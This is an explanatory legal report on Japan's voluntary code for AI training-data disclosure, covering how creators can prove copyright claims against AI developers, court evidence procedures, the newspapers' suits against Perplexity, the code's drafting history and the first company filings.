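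Deleting the model would be much more serious for the developer. Under Article 112(2), a court can order the destruction of things that constituted the infringing act, things the infringement produced, and equipment used only to infringe. The subcommittee thought a trained model is usually none of these, because it is not a copy of the works and can generate material that doesn't resemble them.

The subcommittee made an exception for a model that is highly likely to generate material similar to its training works. A court could find that such a model still contains the works' expression and treat it as a copy. The subcommittee expected this to be true of many models that developers had trained in order to reproduce the works. An illustrator who proves that a developer fine-tuned a model for an enjoyment purpose therefore has a better chance of having that model destroyed. But she can't have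 it destroyed if a copyright exception covers the copying, even if the model counts as a copy.

A creator might prefer to have only the influence of her own work removed from the model. The subcommittee thought courts would normally refuse to order this. There may be no reliable way to remove that influence, and retraining the model without the work could take as much time and money as the original training.

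Copyright infringement can also be a crime, but only if it was intentional.

### Getting evidence through the courts

The Cabinet Office's code directs people who want information by other means to two procedures in the Code of Civil Procedure, party inquiries under Article 163 and applications for document production orders under Article 221.

Article 163 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a party to a lawsuit send the other side written questions about matters it needs to prepare its case. Under Article 132-2, a person who has given notice of a planned lawsuit can ask similar questions before filing it. Neither procedure limits a creator to asking about web addresses, so she could ask whether a particular drawing was in the training data. But nothing compels an answer. The opponent may decline if answering would take unreasonable time or expense, or if the question concerns technical or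 professional secrets that a witness could refuse to reveal. A creator can also send questions only to her opponent, so if she is suing a user, she can't send them to the developer.

A document production order is compulsory. Article 221 requires the applicant to identify the document, summarise it, and state who holds it, what it would prove and why the holder must produce it. This is hard for a creator who has never seen the developer's records. Article 222 helps a little. If identifying the document is extremely difficult, she need only describe it well enough for the holder to recognise it. If a party disobeys the order, Article 224 allows the court to accept the applicant's account of what the document contains. If she also can't reasonably use other evidence to prove the fact she wanted the document to establish, the court may accept that fact as true.

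The Copyright Act also has its own rule on producing documents. In an infringement case, Article 114-3 lets the court order the other party to produce documents needed to prove the infringement or calculate the loss, unless that party has legitimate grounds to refuse. A developer might argue that its crawl records are trade secrets, but this doesn't automatically defeat the creator's application. The judge can inspect the records in private to decide whether the objection is justified, and can restrict what the creator and her lawyers may do with them.

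When the developer is not a party, Article 226 lets the court ask it to send documents but not compel it to. The court can also order it to produce documents under the general rules, but not under Article 114-3, which applies only between the parties.

According to Chambers, a court-appointed expert in a patent case can enter the defendant's premises, inspect its servers and report on what is there. Copyright owners have no equivalent procedure, though such an expert would be well suited to searching a dataset for copies of a drawing.

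A creator who fears that records will disappear can ask the court to preserve evidence under Article 234, even before she sues. This could matter for training logs because the code's request that companies keep them applies only "for a certain period of time".

According to Chambers, a claimant seeking a production order must first make a prima facie case that the documents are necessary to prove infringement. A judge is unlikely to order a search of a developer's training records based on an illustrator's general suspicion that AI companies use everything online. With a "yes" under Principle 2, she could ask specifically for the crawl records for her own site and explain why she expects to find something in them. This may be the main value of an inquiry to her, since it could lead to much better evidence than the answer itself.

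### An illustrator's claim

Suppose an illustrator has a small website that shows only her own pictures. She discovers that a company's image generator, given short prompts that do not mention her, repeatedly produces near-copies of several of the pictures. Other people have begun posting the near-copies online.

The creator should save the prompts, outputs and dates of her own tests, because they show how the model behaves. She should also collect near-copies that other people have generated and published, because the company could argue that she wasn't wronged by copies she requested herself.

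She looks first at the company's outline disclosure. Its general answers prove almost nothing about her pictures, but it names the crawler and a public dataset. Her site's visitor log may show that this crawler downloaded her image files on a certain date, which would be good evidence that the company, or whoever ran the crawler, copied them. The dataset may have an entry for one of her pictures, although the company might have removed it before training.

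Next she sends an inquiry under Principle 2 with the address of the page that shows her pictures. The company may answer yes or no, or refuse to answer.

A yes answer alone does not prove that anyone copied a particular picture, because the crawler may have saved the page's text without the image files.

The company's answer is much stronger evidence when combined with the outputs. One near-copy of a simple drawing could be chance, but near-copies of several distinctive pictures, all from a site the company says it crawled, are very hard to explain unless the model trained on the originals. A court could reasonably infer that it did, and then presume dependence.

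She can use the same evidence to claim that the training was unlawful, but for that claim it proves only that the company copied her pictures. The company will plead that it copied them for data analysis, and even frequent near-copies may not prove that it intended the model to produce them. Records of any fine-tuning on her pictures would be better evidence, but Principle 2 does not cover them, so she would have to seek them through the court.

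**If the answer is no,** the company will probably cite that answer to dispute dependence, since a work's absence from the training data counts against it. But the near-copies still support the presumption, because the company may have collected reposted copies from another site.

She could ask about other sites where she has found her pictures, up to any limit the company sets on inquiries. The company would have a much stronger defence if it had searched the dataset for the images themselves and found nothing. The code does not call for that search, though the company might choose to do it once she sues.

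**If the company refuses,** she has no more evidence than before. A judge has a specific power to treat disobedience to a production order as an admission, but not silence under a voluntary code. She can still sue over the outputs, because their close resemblance to her pictures may establish dependence, and then apply for the records under Article 114-3.

Whatever the answer, she still has to show that the company is responsible for what its users generate. She should therefore report the near-copies, with examples, to the company's contact point for rights holders as soon as she can. If the system keeps producing them and the company does nothing, she can show that it knew of the problem and took no measures to stop it. Here, a dated complaint could help her more than an answer about her domain.

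The Agency for Cultural Affairs' subcommittee thinks that if a creator wins a claim over an AI company's outputs, a court could order technical restrictions to prevent more near-copies. The court could also order the company to remove her pictures from the dataset if the company is likely to use it again for AI development. So she might get her pictures out of future training by suing over outputs, even if Article 30-4 covered the original training.

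### If she sues the user instead

Now suppose a drinks company generated one of the near-copies and put it in an advertisement, and the illustrator sues the company. She no longer has to show that the developer is responsible for the output, and Article 30-4 doesn't excuse an advertisement that displays her creative expression to the public.

If the drinks company's designer uploaded her picture and asked for something like it, the designer knew the work, so dependence is easy to establish and the training data hardly matters. Uploading the picture may itself have infringed her copyright. The subcommittee accepts that Article 30-4 can cover works people enter as prompts, but not when they do so to generate something similar.

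If the designer typed only a general description and had never seen the creator's work, the creator can rely on the close resemblance or on evidence that the model trained on her picture. In this case, it would help her if the developer confirmed that the model had trained on it.

The developer holds the facts that could rebut the presumption against the drinks company. A designer using an online image generator cannot normally see its training data or know how its output filter works. The drinks company would have to get this information from the developer, perhaps under a contract. It probably couldn't rely on an answer under Principle 3, because users who ask under that principle pledge not to use the answer for litigation. If the developer won't help, the drinks company may lose on a point it cannot check.

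Even so, the illustrator may not recover damages from a user who was not negligent. Chambers lists factors a court might consider, including whether a person reviewed the output, whether the prompt was meant to imitate an existing work, and whether the user relied on the provider's terms. The scale of the use can also matter. A company that publishes a picture nationwide without searching for similar images seems more likely to be negligent than a student who puts it on a club poster.

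An innocent user still has to stop using the picture if the court grants an injunction. The user may also have to pay a reasonable licence fee as unjust enrichment. The fee could be the illustrator's most realistic source of money if the designer acted carefully and the developer escapes liability.

The exception for private copying may cover someone who generates the same image only to look at it at home, but posting it online is a separate act that needs its own justification. If the poster is anonymous, the Cabinet Office's code refers to another procedure, in which the illustrator asks the social media company for the poster's details under Japan's law on online platforms. Information about the training data would be of little use to her until she knew whom to sue.

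### The newspapers' suits against Perplexity

The leading Japanese cases are about an AI search service run by Perplexity, an American company. The service searches the web and writes an answer to the user's question. In *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴*, Yo Ota and Masaya Sasaki (2025) of the law firm Nishimura & Asahi contrast this with a conventional search engine, which gives users a list of links.

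The Yomiuri Shimbun sued Perplexity in August 2025. *Japan's Yomiuri newspaper sues Perplexity over free-riding, seeks injunction, damages* (Sekiguchi, 2025) reported that it was the first major Japanese media organisation to sue the company over unlicensed use of online news. The newspaper wants an injunction and about ¥2.1 billion in damages, according to the OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026).

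The Asahi Shimbun and the Nikkei jointly sued Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Top Japan News Outlets Sue Perplexity for Copyright Breach* (2025) reported that they are seeking an injunction and ¥2.2 billion each. According to Hogan Lovells' case tracker entry, *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, they allege that Perplexity copied and stored their articles without permission, ignored robots.txt and other technical restrictions, and displayed inaccurate summaries under the newspapers' names. They invoke their rights of reproduction, adaptation and public transmission.

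The two newspapers also argue that the false answers were unfair competition, because Perplexity named them and cited their articles as its sources (Chambers, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, 2026). Because this argument concerns damage to the newspapers' credibility, it doesn't depend on what any model trained on and could succeed even if Article 30-4 or another copyright exception covered the copying.

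The newspapers' case is easier to prove than the illustrator's. When an answer cites an article, the publisher knows which article to compare with it, and the citation is strong evidence that the answer depended on that article. Publishers can also check their server logs for visits by Perplexity's crawler. So they have little need for an inquiry like the one in Principle 2 to connect an answer with its source. They still have to show that the answers contain protected expression and not just the facts, and they may need Perplexity's records to prove how many articles it stored.

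The robots.txt allegation may do little to defeat an Article 30-4 defense unless the newspapers sell, or plan to sell, databases for analysis. It could matter more if Perplexity relies on Article 47-5, because internet search services using that exception have to respect robots.txt.

Perplexity was disputing the claims in May 2026, according to the OECD's *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026). Abe, Ikubo & Katayama described both suits as still pending in early September. No known Japanese judgment applies Article 30-4 to generative AI, so the burdens and presumptions described here rest on ordinary copyright law and non-binding guidance. Even a judgment against Perplexity might not settle how an illustrator can prove what an image model was trained on, because an AI search service can be liable for the articles it retrieves even if it never trained a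 model on them.

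## Was disclosure meant to help creators bring claims?

The government meant the code partly to help creators bring claims. It wrote Principle 2 for people pursuing legal claims, and at least one member of the expert panel expected AI companies to be among the defendants. But the secretariat presented the code mainly as a way to build trust between AI companies and creators, and it hoped individual inquiries would let them resolve matters outside court. Before publishing the first draft for comment, it also narrowed what a claimant could ask.

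### The purposes in the text

In the Cabinet Office's translation, the adopted code's stated aim is to balance progress in generative AI with appropriate protection of intellectual property, so that rights holders and users have a safe and secure environment. The purpose clause mentions neither litigation nor compensation. It covers users as well as rights holders, which Okumura praised at the panel's meeting on 12 December 2025. He cited that day's news of a deal between Disney and OpenAI, which he saw as letting people make videos with Disney characters without fear of a lawsuit. A safe environment in this sense would mean fewer claims against users.

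The government expects the outline disclosures under Principle 1 to deepen mutual understanding, help people make their own judgments and make generative AI more trustworthy. The head of the secretariat also told the panel that companies disclosing a reasonable amount would earn trust and win customers. Only the contact point item in Principle 1 mentions relief for rights holders, and that relief would come from the company, not from a court.

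Principle 2 is more directly connected with claims, because only people in or preparing legal proceedings may use it. The drafters probably expected these people to use the answers in their cases, since there would otherwise be little reason to reserve the inquiries for them. Users who ask under Principle 3, however, must promise not to use the answer to start proceedings. The earlier drafts make the reason for that promise clearer.

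### The first draft

The panel began meeting in 2023 and resumed its work in October 2025. At its ninth meeting, it discussed whether the government should promote transparency through voluntary guidelines. On 12 December, the secretariat presented a draft code.

Under that draft, someone in or preparing legal proceedings could ask for the details of anything in a company's outline disclosure, and the company would also give its opinion on the request. The adopted rule is much narrower and only lets them ask about a web address or similar item. The outline covers how a company trained its model, so an illustrator might have asked whether the company had fine-tuned the model on a set of her drawings. The answer could have been evidence of an enjoyment purpose.

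Several panel members saw that companies might help their opponents by disclosing information. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Nakahara expected creators to use Principle 2 when claiming damages from an AI company, either as the infringer or as jointly liable with someone else. He asked how this would fit with the rules on evidence in civil cases, and whether a company could announce in advance that it would not answer its opponents. Atsushi Okada said that what a company discloses to an opponent, and when, is partly a question of litigation strategy. Okumura wanted the code to say explicitly that companies could refuse in such cases. He worried that start-ups would disclose incomplete information without understanding the consequences and confuse the dispute further.

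The head of the secretariat did not dispute Nakahara's reading when he replied. The exchange is good evidence that people discussing the draft understood Principle 2 as helping creators bring claims, including claims against the company that makes the disclosure.

Two weeks later the government published a revised draft for comment, the Cabinet Office's *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency* (title in translation). Under this draft, an inquiry could ask only whether a URL or similar item was in the data. The draft advised companies to consider their litigation strategy when they were the opposing party, but it did not give them the blanket right to refuse that Okumura wanted. The panel's objections probably led the secretariat to narrow the question, since it made the change so soon after hearing them.

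The pledge in Principle 3 not to use an answer to start legal proceedings seems to have a similar origin. In the draft of 12 December, a user only had to supply the output, the prompt, the intended use and the URL. Atsushi Okada noticed that a rights holder could get round the stricter conditions of Principle 2 by generating a similar picture and asking as a user. Okumura objected to the same loophole, and Tamura agreed that the two principles were out of balance. The published draft then included the pledge. So the drafters probably wanted to stop claimants from avoiding Principle 2, not to keep information about training data out of court altogether.

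The panel also persuaded the secretariat to drop two figures. The first draft suggested that companies might accept up to five items per request and one request per person per week. Okada thought these numbers could mislead people, because an owner who had found many near-copies might reasonably ask about a sixth item, and someone who stayed within the limits might still be abusing the process. The published draft referred only to a limit within a reasonable period.

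### The consultation and the April hearings

The government took comments from 26 December 2025 to 26 January 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, it received 2,161, including repeat submissions from the same person or body. Companies and other organisations sent 99 of them. The summary lists the opinions without their authors or the number of people who held each one, so it doesn't show which views were most common.

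A note at the end of the published draft listed "the status of Principles 2 and 3" among the matters the government still had to consider, so the government had not finally decided what role individual inquiries would have. Commenters disagreed more sharply about that role than about the outline disclosure.

One person argued that Principle 2 would help too late, because legal proceedings need considerable preparation and the owner needs to know about the training data before that stage. Others wanted companies to publish enough data that nobody would have to ask. A commenter on Principle 3 could not understand the pledge, and asked whether a user who found that a company had trained on pirated or leaked material would really be unable to use this in a lawsuit.

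Opponents replied that owners already had enough ways to obtain information, such as inquiries through bar associations or between the parties before or after filing a case. Another commenter doubted that a company would volunteer information that could hurt it when someone was preparing to sue.

Disclosure could also help defendants. One supporter of Principle 1 suggested that publishing information about a company's internal controls could help the company and its directors escape liability. On this view, a company might disclose its precautions to help defend itself if sued.

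The panel heard from interested organisations on 21 and 23 April. The minutes of the first hearing, AI時代の知的財産権検討会 (2026), list papers from the newspaper association, the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), the Business Software Alliance and the Japan Intellectual Property Association. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the second hearing list papers from publishers, commercial broadcasters, the recording industry, the electronics industry and a group of AI companies.

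Neither list includes an association of individual authors or illustrators. In the written comments, though, some people had said artists were closing social media accounts or deleting posts to keep their work out of training. Another commenter described people generating close imitations of a particular illustrator's work to damage the illustrator's reputation, and said an individual could do only so much about this by hiring a lawyer. Several commenters asked for a standard inquiry form for individuals, or for lower fees and exemptions. The adopted code warns against fees that deter people but contains neither a form nor an exemption for individuals.

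### What rights holders wanted

CODA, which combats piracy of Japanese content abroad, argued most clearly for disclosure as a source of evidence. It told the panel that even when an AI output closely resembles an existing work, the owner finds it extremely hard to prove that the developer trained on the work or that the output depends on it. CODA considered disclosure an important clue that would make investigations more effective.

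This applies more to claims about the training than to claims about near-identical outputs, where the resemblance itself can establish dependence. CODA also asked the government to remind companies that training itself is unlawful if enjoyment is one of its purposes, but the adopted code contains no such reminder.

CODA did not expect disclosure alone to solve the problem. In its written opinion of 21 April, it said that the known cases of infringement involved foreign companies and feared that companies that followed a voluntary code would lose out to those that ignored it. It wanted the secretariat to explain the code to foreign companies and monitor whether they followed it. For the time being, it preferred a working code to penalties.

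The book, magazine and digital publishers wanted licences to be the rule, particularly for commercial AI. Their joint paper also asked that companies relying on a copyright exception disclose their position, with criteria and examples of what they considered non-infringing. This could have helped creators prepare claims. If a company had said it could lawfully fine-tune a model to reproduce a manga character, the publisher would have known the company's defence in advance and could have challenged its reading of Article 30-4. Under the adopted code, a company need only report how it meets the general request not to infringe intellectual property, so it can leave out its legal reasoning.

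The commercial broadcasters' association thought some developers were already outside the exception. In its slides, it complained that developers were using works without permission in training that had an enjoyment purpose, and might also be using illegal uploads. It supported Principle 1 and considered it appropriate to ask about training data. If the broadcasters are right about the developers' purposes, they could sue without any change to Article 30-4, but they would need evidence about particular companies and programmes. The general answers that the government accepts under Principle 1 would seldom provide that evidence.

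The Recording Industry Association of Japan had a broader group of claims in mind. It wanted the code's protective measures to cover interests close to intellectual property, such as a performer's publicity rights and interests protected by unfair competition law. Principle 2 does refer to "legally protected interests", but after the consultation the secretariat tied these to works such as films and music. A singer who complains that a system imitates her voice in entirely new songs might therefore have trouble showing that she qualifies to request disclosure. The association also asked, unsuccessfully, for more detail about training records, which mattered for claims because a court cannot order a company to produce records it never made.

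The newspaper association had been asking for better protection of news content since May 2023, according to its April slides. It had also objected to technical limits on disclosure in December 2025, in comments on a separate government guideline for AI. It asked the government to delete the words "technically possible" from a passage on transparency and to base disclosure requirements on whether the information was necessary, arguing that AI systems are already criticised as black boxes.

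Under a necessity test, a company still could not recover records that no longer exist. But the newspapers identified a weakness in a technical test, because a company partly controls what is technically possible by choosing which records to keep.

### Why the industry objected

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the government to delete Principles 2 and 3, arguing mainly that training data is irrelevant to infringement. The alliance said in January 2026 that Article 30-4 permits training because the developer is analysing the works and not enjoying their expression. It added that models learn patterns across an entire dataset, so nobody can trace an output to one source. If an output resembles a work, it said, the resemblance more likely reflects features that recur throughout the data, such as a famous character's. The alliance therefore wanted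 courts to examine the output and how it was produced.

That is a reasonable account of how a court decides similarity, but a claim involves more than similarity. The alliance itself says a court should consider evidence of independent creation, and whether the model was trained on the earlier work is directly relevant to that. It also urges the government to follow the General Understanding, under which a court would normally presume dependence if the model was trained on the work. Training data is also clearly relevant when a creator argues that Article 30-4 does not apply.

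The alliance had better arguments about fairness and security. It did not want the government to favour one side in private copyright disputes by pressing the other to disclose confidential information. It also pointed out that if a company trained a security filter on malicious web addresses, an attacker could ask whether a certain address was in the training data, learn that the filter recognised it, and switch to another. The government partly dealt with this problem by protecting information related to safety and security.

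The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) considered transparency about training data a legitimate goal, but argued that companies should only have to give high-level information. It objected to disclosures triggered by a dispute because, if someone merely considering a lawsuit can request information, the AI company must make the first assessment of whether the claim is legitimate, which CCIA thought was a court's job. It also feared that a voluntary code would reopen questions about the legality of training that Japan had already settled.

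Under the adopted text, a company considers whether the person is really preparing a case and why she is asking about a particular address. It does not have to decide whether she would win, so CCIA's worry about assessing claims is somewhat overstated. The company might still have a financial interest in deciding that she does not qualify.

The Japan Association of New Economy wanted companies to have that discretion, so that they could refuse anyone without objective proof, such as a letter showing that a lawyer had taken the case. It said that otherwise people without a proper legal basis could use inquiries to fish for information. It also said that a person who breaks a promise made under a voluntary code may never compensate the company, whereas a court can order the parties to keep a trade secret confidential.

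The association's strongest criticism was that the code would burden companies without doing much for creators. Details of a model's architecture would not help an individual creator identify or prove an infringement. The association argued that owners want to know whether a developer used their work, and want AI systems to stop producing infringing material. Principle 2 would help only people who had already found a similar output and were preparing a case. The association expected few such people, but companies would still have to set up a system for answering inquiries.

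The government accepted a little of this. It removed parameter settings from the information that companies should publish about training, but kept architecture in the outline.

The association opposed the draft but accepted, in a fallback proposal, that inquiries could have a limited role in preparing claims. It proposed limiting disclosure under Principle 2 to the minimum that a claimant needs to identify documents for a court, which would then decide whether the company had to produce them. The adopted rule works roughly this way, since a creator who receives a "yes" knows which records to ask the court for.

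ABEJA, an AI company speaking for a group of 11 companies, objected that the EU's AI Act has nothing equivalent to Principles 2 and 3. That difference makes Japan's request unusual, but not necessarily unreasonable.

### What changed before adoption

The secretariat presented the revised text on 18 August 2026. It had removed the reference to the EU's AI Act as a model, partly to avoid misunderstandings about the code, which was only soft law. The table lists the changes most likely to affect creators' claims.

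| Change after the consultation | Likely effect on a creator's claim |
|---|---|
| The code now states expressly that it is not legally binding | A company that refuses to answer is not breaking a legal duty under the code |
| Each principle now refers to trade secrets and information about safety and security | A company has a clearer ground for withholding details |
| A company can explain a refusal by showing that disclosure is technically impossible | A creator may get no answer if the company cannot search its records |
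| People should not criticise a company at once merely for leaving out part of its outline | Companies may feel less pressure to publish useful information |
| More contractors, in-house systems and specialised systems fall outside the code | A creator has fewer companies to ask |
| The code no longer has an exception for open-source software | A company cannot answer just by naming the software and its licence |
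| The outline now covers data used in retrieval-augmented generation | News publishers may learn more about AI search services |

Most of these changes favour companies, though some matter less than they appear. The earlier draft was already voluntary, so the express statement did not take any enforceable right away from creators.

The change to confidential information was also mixed for companies. They gained a protection that they can cite under each principle, but in theory it covers less than before. The December draft exempted any information belonging to companies from disclosure, "including, but not limited to, trade secrets", while the final Japanese text protects only sensitive information.

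Deleting the open-source exception clearly helps creators. Under the December draft, a company that found disclosure difficult because it used open-source software could instead name the software and its licence. One commenter pointed out that a company could abuse this by training an open-source model further on its own data, then refusing to discuss that data because the model was open source. This would have been especially bad for illustrators, because Article 30-4 might not apply to fine-tuning on one artist's drawings. The Cabinet Office's minutes record that both companies and rights holders had questioned the exception.

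The government also kept Principles 2 and 3. On 20 August, the Business Software Alliance welcomed the narrower scope but again asked for both principles to be deleted. It warned that companies would have to respond before anyone had established that the claimant had a right to sue. It also mentioned that the secretariat had been following AB 412, a failed California bill that would have required developers to disclose copyrighted training works when the copyright owners asked. The secretariat's interest in that bill and its refusal to drop the two principles suggest that it wanted creators to be able to get answers about their own work.

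The government had other plans besides the code for helping owners enforce their rights. *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reported that the annual intellectual property strategy set up work on the code, stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement. The latter two could address problems that disclosure does not, such as low damages and the cost of suing alone.

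### Settling matters outside court

In August, Atsushi Okada again doubted that companies would answer their opponents. The secretariat replied that the defendant might be someone other than the company being asked. It hoped Principles 2 and 3 would lead the parties to deal with matters constructively and on their own initiative, outside litigation. It said it would watch how this worked and consider legislation if necessary.

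This is compatible with reserving Principle 2 for people in or preparing legal proceedings, because many disputes end before a judgment, and an answer can help someone pursue a claim without becoming evidence in court. An illustrator might ask about her website while preparing a claim, then use a "yes" to negotiate the removal of her pictures from the company's dataset. If her dispute is with an advertiser that published a near-copy, confirmation from the developer might persuade the advertiser to withdraw it and pay her.

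The secretariat also told the panel that the wider system it envisaged included payment to rights holders. But the code gives nobody a right to payment, so any payment would depend on what each side could gain or lose by refusing to settle. Sadoshima, another panel member, had warned in December that Japan had no content company on Disney's scale, and that its entertainment businesses lacked the power to bargain with companies like OpenAI and Google. An individual illustrator has even less power. If she can show only that a developer crawled her site, the developer can refuse to pay and reply that Article 30-4 allowed it to copy her pictures. She would have a better chance of a settlement if she also had near-copies of her drawings generated by the model, or evidence that the developer had trained the model to produce them.

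## What have companies disclosed so far, and do their reasons for refusing hold?

Five companies filed disclosures on 26 October 2026, the first day the secretariat accepted them. Google and ABEJA declined to answer individual inquiries, while SB Intuitions agreed to answer them within limits. Google's main technical argument is weak because it describes what a finished model contains, while the code concerns the data used to train it. ABEJA says it doesn't have the addresses it crawled. If so, it can't look them up for existing datasets, but it could start recording them for future ones.

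### The first filings

春夏冬 reported that the first five companies on the secretariat's list, as updated on 27 October, were ABEJA, Google, Truth-Science, By My Side Labs and SB Intuitions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta were not among them. Their absence is weak evidence of their intentions, since the code sets no deadline for accepting it and the secretariat warned that new filings could take time to appear. A company that has trouble publishing on its own site can send its document to the Cabinet Office, which will host it.

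CODA, the anti-piracy group, had feared that foreign companies would ignore the code. Google filed on the first day but declined two of the three principles. A creator therefore can't reliably tell from the list how much a company discloses, and has to open each company's page to find out.

Google's document covers the foundation models and generative AI services the company offers to the public in Japan, and goes through the items in Principle 1. Google also publishes a list of its crawlers, and site owners can use a control called Google-Extended to choose whether Google may use their content for purposes such as training.

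Google-Extended is a name that a site owner writes in robots.txt. It has no crawler of its own, so Google's ordinary crawlers still fetch the pages. A photographer can use it to refuse AI training without disappearing from Google's search results. But she can't tell from her visitor log whether Google fetched a page for search or for AI training, because the same crawlers collect pages for both.

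SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese language models, listed two separate crawlers in *Our Crawlers* as of April 2026. One is for AI development and information analysis, and the other visits websites when a user of the company's Sarashina service asks a question. The company says it doesn't use data from the second for AI development. An illustrator who finds the first crawler in her server log has fairly good evidence that SB Intuitions collected her pages for AI development or analysis, while a visit from the second would suggest only that somebody had asked Sarashina a question.

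The companies differ most on individual inquiries:

| Company | Answers inquiries under Principles 2 and 3? | Reason or condition | What a creator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No | The request does not reflect technical reality | Use Google-Extended to refuse future training |
| ABEJA | No | It does not hold the URLs it crawled | Search the datasets that ABEJA has made public |
| SB Intuitions | Yes, as far as it judges reasonable | The answer depends on what records it has kept | Send a request through its inquiry form |

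SB Intuitions accepted the code for its Sarashina3 series and other models. According to 春夏冬, the company will tell people whether an address is in its training or validation data, or among the sources of that data. It has also published a policy describing what it will answer and roughly how long a response will take.

The words "as far as it judges reasonable" give SB Intuitions a lot of discretion. However, the code already limits inquiries to information that a company can easily access and check, so creators may not lose much because of this condition. How much a creator learns will depend mainly on which records the company kept while preparing its data.

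### What happens to a web address before training

A company's crawler needs a page's address to fetch the page. *独自日本語Webコーパス構築のための巡回クロール基盤構築* (石原, 2026), a set of slides about SB Intuitions' own crawler, describes how crawlers generally work. The program takes an address from a queue, fetches and analyses the page, adds any new addresses it finds to the queue, and repeats. Whether anyone can look up a page's address later depends on whether the company saves it.

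WARC, the standard format for web archives, stores each page's address with its contents. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes free archives of the web, uses this format and offers an index in which anyone can look up a domain. The index covers billions of pages, so the kind of lookup the code describes is technically possible at that scale.

The developer next extracts the main text from each page and filters out unwanted material, such as spam, pages in the wrong language and badly written text. Filtering often removes most of what the crawler collected, so the developer needs a list of the remaining pages to confirm that a particular page reached the training dataset.

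Such lists are also practical. FineWeb, a public dataset of about 15 trillion tokens that the AI company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl, stores each text with its original web address. The image dataset LAION-5B, which developers used to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, consists of nearly six billion links to images with their captions, so anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the linked sites.

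Deduplication can lead a company to give an accurate but misleading answer about its training data. The same text often appears on many websites, and developers remove the extra copies because repetition wastes computing power and makes a model more likely to memorise the text. Suppose a novelist publishes a short story on her own site and a fan reposts it on a forum. The developer's software may keep the forum copy and discard hers. If she then asks whether the training data includes her site, the company could search its final dataset and truthfully answer no, even though the model trained on her story.

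The company could avoid this by recording which pages it treated as duplicates. Otherwise, it could at least tell her whether it had searched the original crawl or only the final dataset.

A developer may also lack web addresses for data it gets from somebody else. The supplier may deliver only the text, and a scanned book never had a web address. If a developer creates synthetic data by using one model to turn a web page into questions and answers for training another, the new text has no address unless the developer records where it came from.

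Shortly before training, the developer converts the text into tokens and usually joins and shuffles the documents. The resulting files normally contain no separate list of web addresses, and neither does the trained model. But the developer can keep the earlier files it made these from. A company loses the record of where a page came from by not saving the addresses, deleting the earlier files, or accepting data without addresses, not by training the model.

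The value of an answer therefore depends on what the company searched:

| What the company can search | What a match shows | What remains possible if there is no match |
|---|---|---|
| Its crawl records | Its crawler fetched something from that address | It got the work from another site or a supplier |
| The addresses in its final dataset | The page survived filtering | It kept a copy from a different address |
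| The address list of a public dataset it used | The page was in that dataset, though the company may have removed it | The work came from another source |
| Text without addresses | Nothing about an address, but a search for a distinctive passage may find the work | The dataset contains an edited or translated version |

### Google's argument that a model is not a database

According to 春夏冬, Google gave three reasons for declining Principles 2 and 3. The first is that a foundation model is not a database and does not store the original training data or URLs.

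This is broadly right about models. They can memorise and reproduce some passages, but nobody can search a model's parameters for a list of the websites it was trained on. However, the code doesn't call for such a search. The question under Principle 2 is whether an address is in the "data used for training or validation purposes", in the Cabinet Office's translation. A company can answer that from its crawl records or dataset without looking at the model.

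Google trains its own foundation models, so it was in a position to keep records of the training data. Its argument would be stronger if it had licensed the models from another company and never seen the data.

### Whether Google could look up an address

Google also says that it currently has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether a particular URL was used for training. This is its most important reason, and it could mean two things.

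It could mean that Google no longer has the records it would need, or that they are in a form nobody can search. The code would accept either as a claim of technical impossibility if Google gave the necessary grounds. Google's general statements about models don't supply those grounds, because they don't cover what happened to the crawl records and datasets.

Alternatively, Google may have the records but no system for answering people. Under the code, that explanation is insufficient unless the company says when the system will be ready. 春夏冬 notes that Google gave technical reasons for not having a system but did not say when it would have one.

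Google-Extended makes it harder to believe that a lookup is completely impossible. To respect a site owner's choice, Google has to know a page's address or domain when it decides whether to use the page. This suggests that Google could build a lookup for future models, though it doesn't prove that Google keeps that information afterwards or can search the data for every model it has released.

The word "reliably" may be Google's best defence. Google has trained many models at different times on different data. To answer reliably, it would have to identify the right model, find the right version of the dataset and account for copies on other sites. A cautious company might prefer to say nothing, because if it wrongly told an illustrator that her site wasn't in the data, the mistake could end up in a lawsuit.

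But the code's typical question is only about a domain, so it is much easier to answer than the one Google seems to be worried about. Google could say that its crawler had fetched pages from the domain but that it couldn't confirm which of them it used for training. That would be weak evidence of training, because the crawler also collects pages for search, but it is more than the illustrator has now. An incomplete record is a better reason to qualify an answer than to refuse every request.

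The number of requests is a more practical concern. CCIA had warned that answering individual requests at scale would be a substantial burden, and Google could receive far more of them than a small Japanese developer. The code partly addresses this by allowing fees and limits. The cost of answering requests is not among the three reasons reported from Google's filing.

### Trade secrets and security

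Google's remaining reason is that publishing this information could reveal trade secrets or safety-related information. This reason is more convincing for some questions than for others.

Telling a site owner that a crawler visited her domain reveals very little, because she can often see the visit in her own log. If Google's crawler identified itself, for example, she may already know that it came.

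Telling a website owner which of her pages remained after filtering is more sensitive, because many such answers together could reveal how the company selects data. Purchased data can be sensitive too. If a publisher had secretly licensed its archive to Google, confirming that the publisher's domain was in the training data might reveal the deal to a freelance photographer whose pictures appeared there.

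The security argument is reasonable for the malicious websites that a company uses to train security filters. But few illustrators will ask about those websites, and a company could decline requests about them while answering others.

The trade-secret argument can justify withholding some answers, but it doesn't justify refusing to consider any requests at all. In the Cabinet Office's sample explanation, the company withholds only a licensor's name. SB Intuitions competes in the same field and was willing to accept both principles, although it may still refuse particular requests.

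### ABEJA's missing addresses

ABEJA says it will not answer inquiries because it doesn't hold the URLs from which it crawled its training datasets. This explanation is more specific than Google's and is about the data rather than the model. If ABEJA saved only the text, searching for a URL would find nothing.

The statement also fits what ABEJA told the expert panel in April about crawlers that start from a newspaper's home page and don't automatically record each page they download. But operators can choose in the software settings whether to record the pages. A crawler has every address in its queue at some point, and tools that write WARC files save those addresses.

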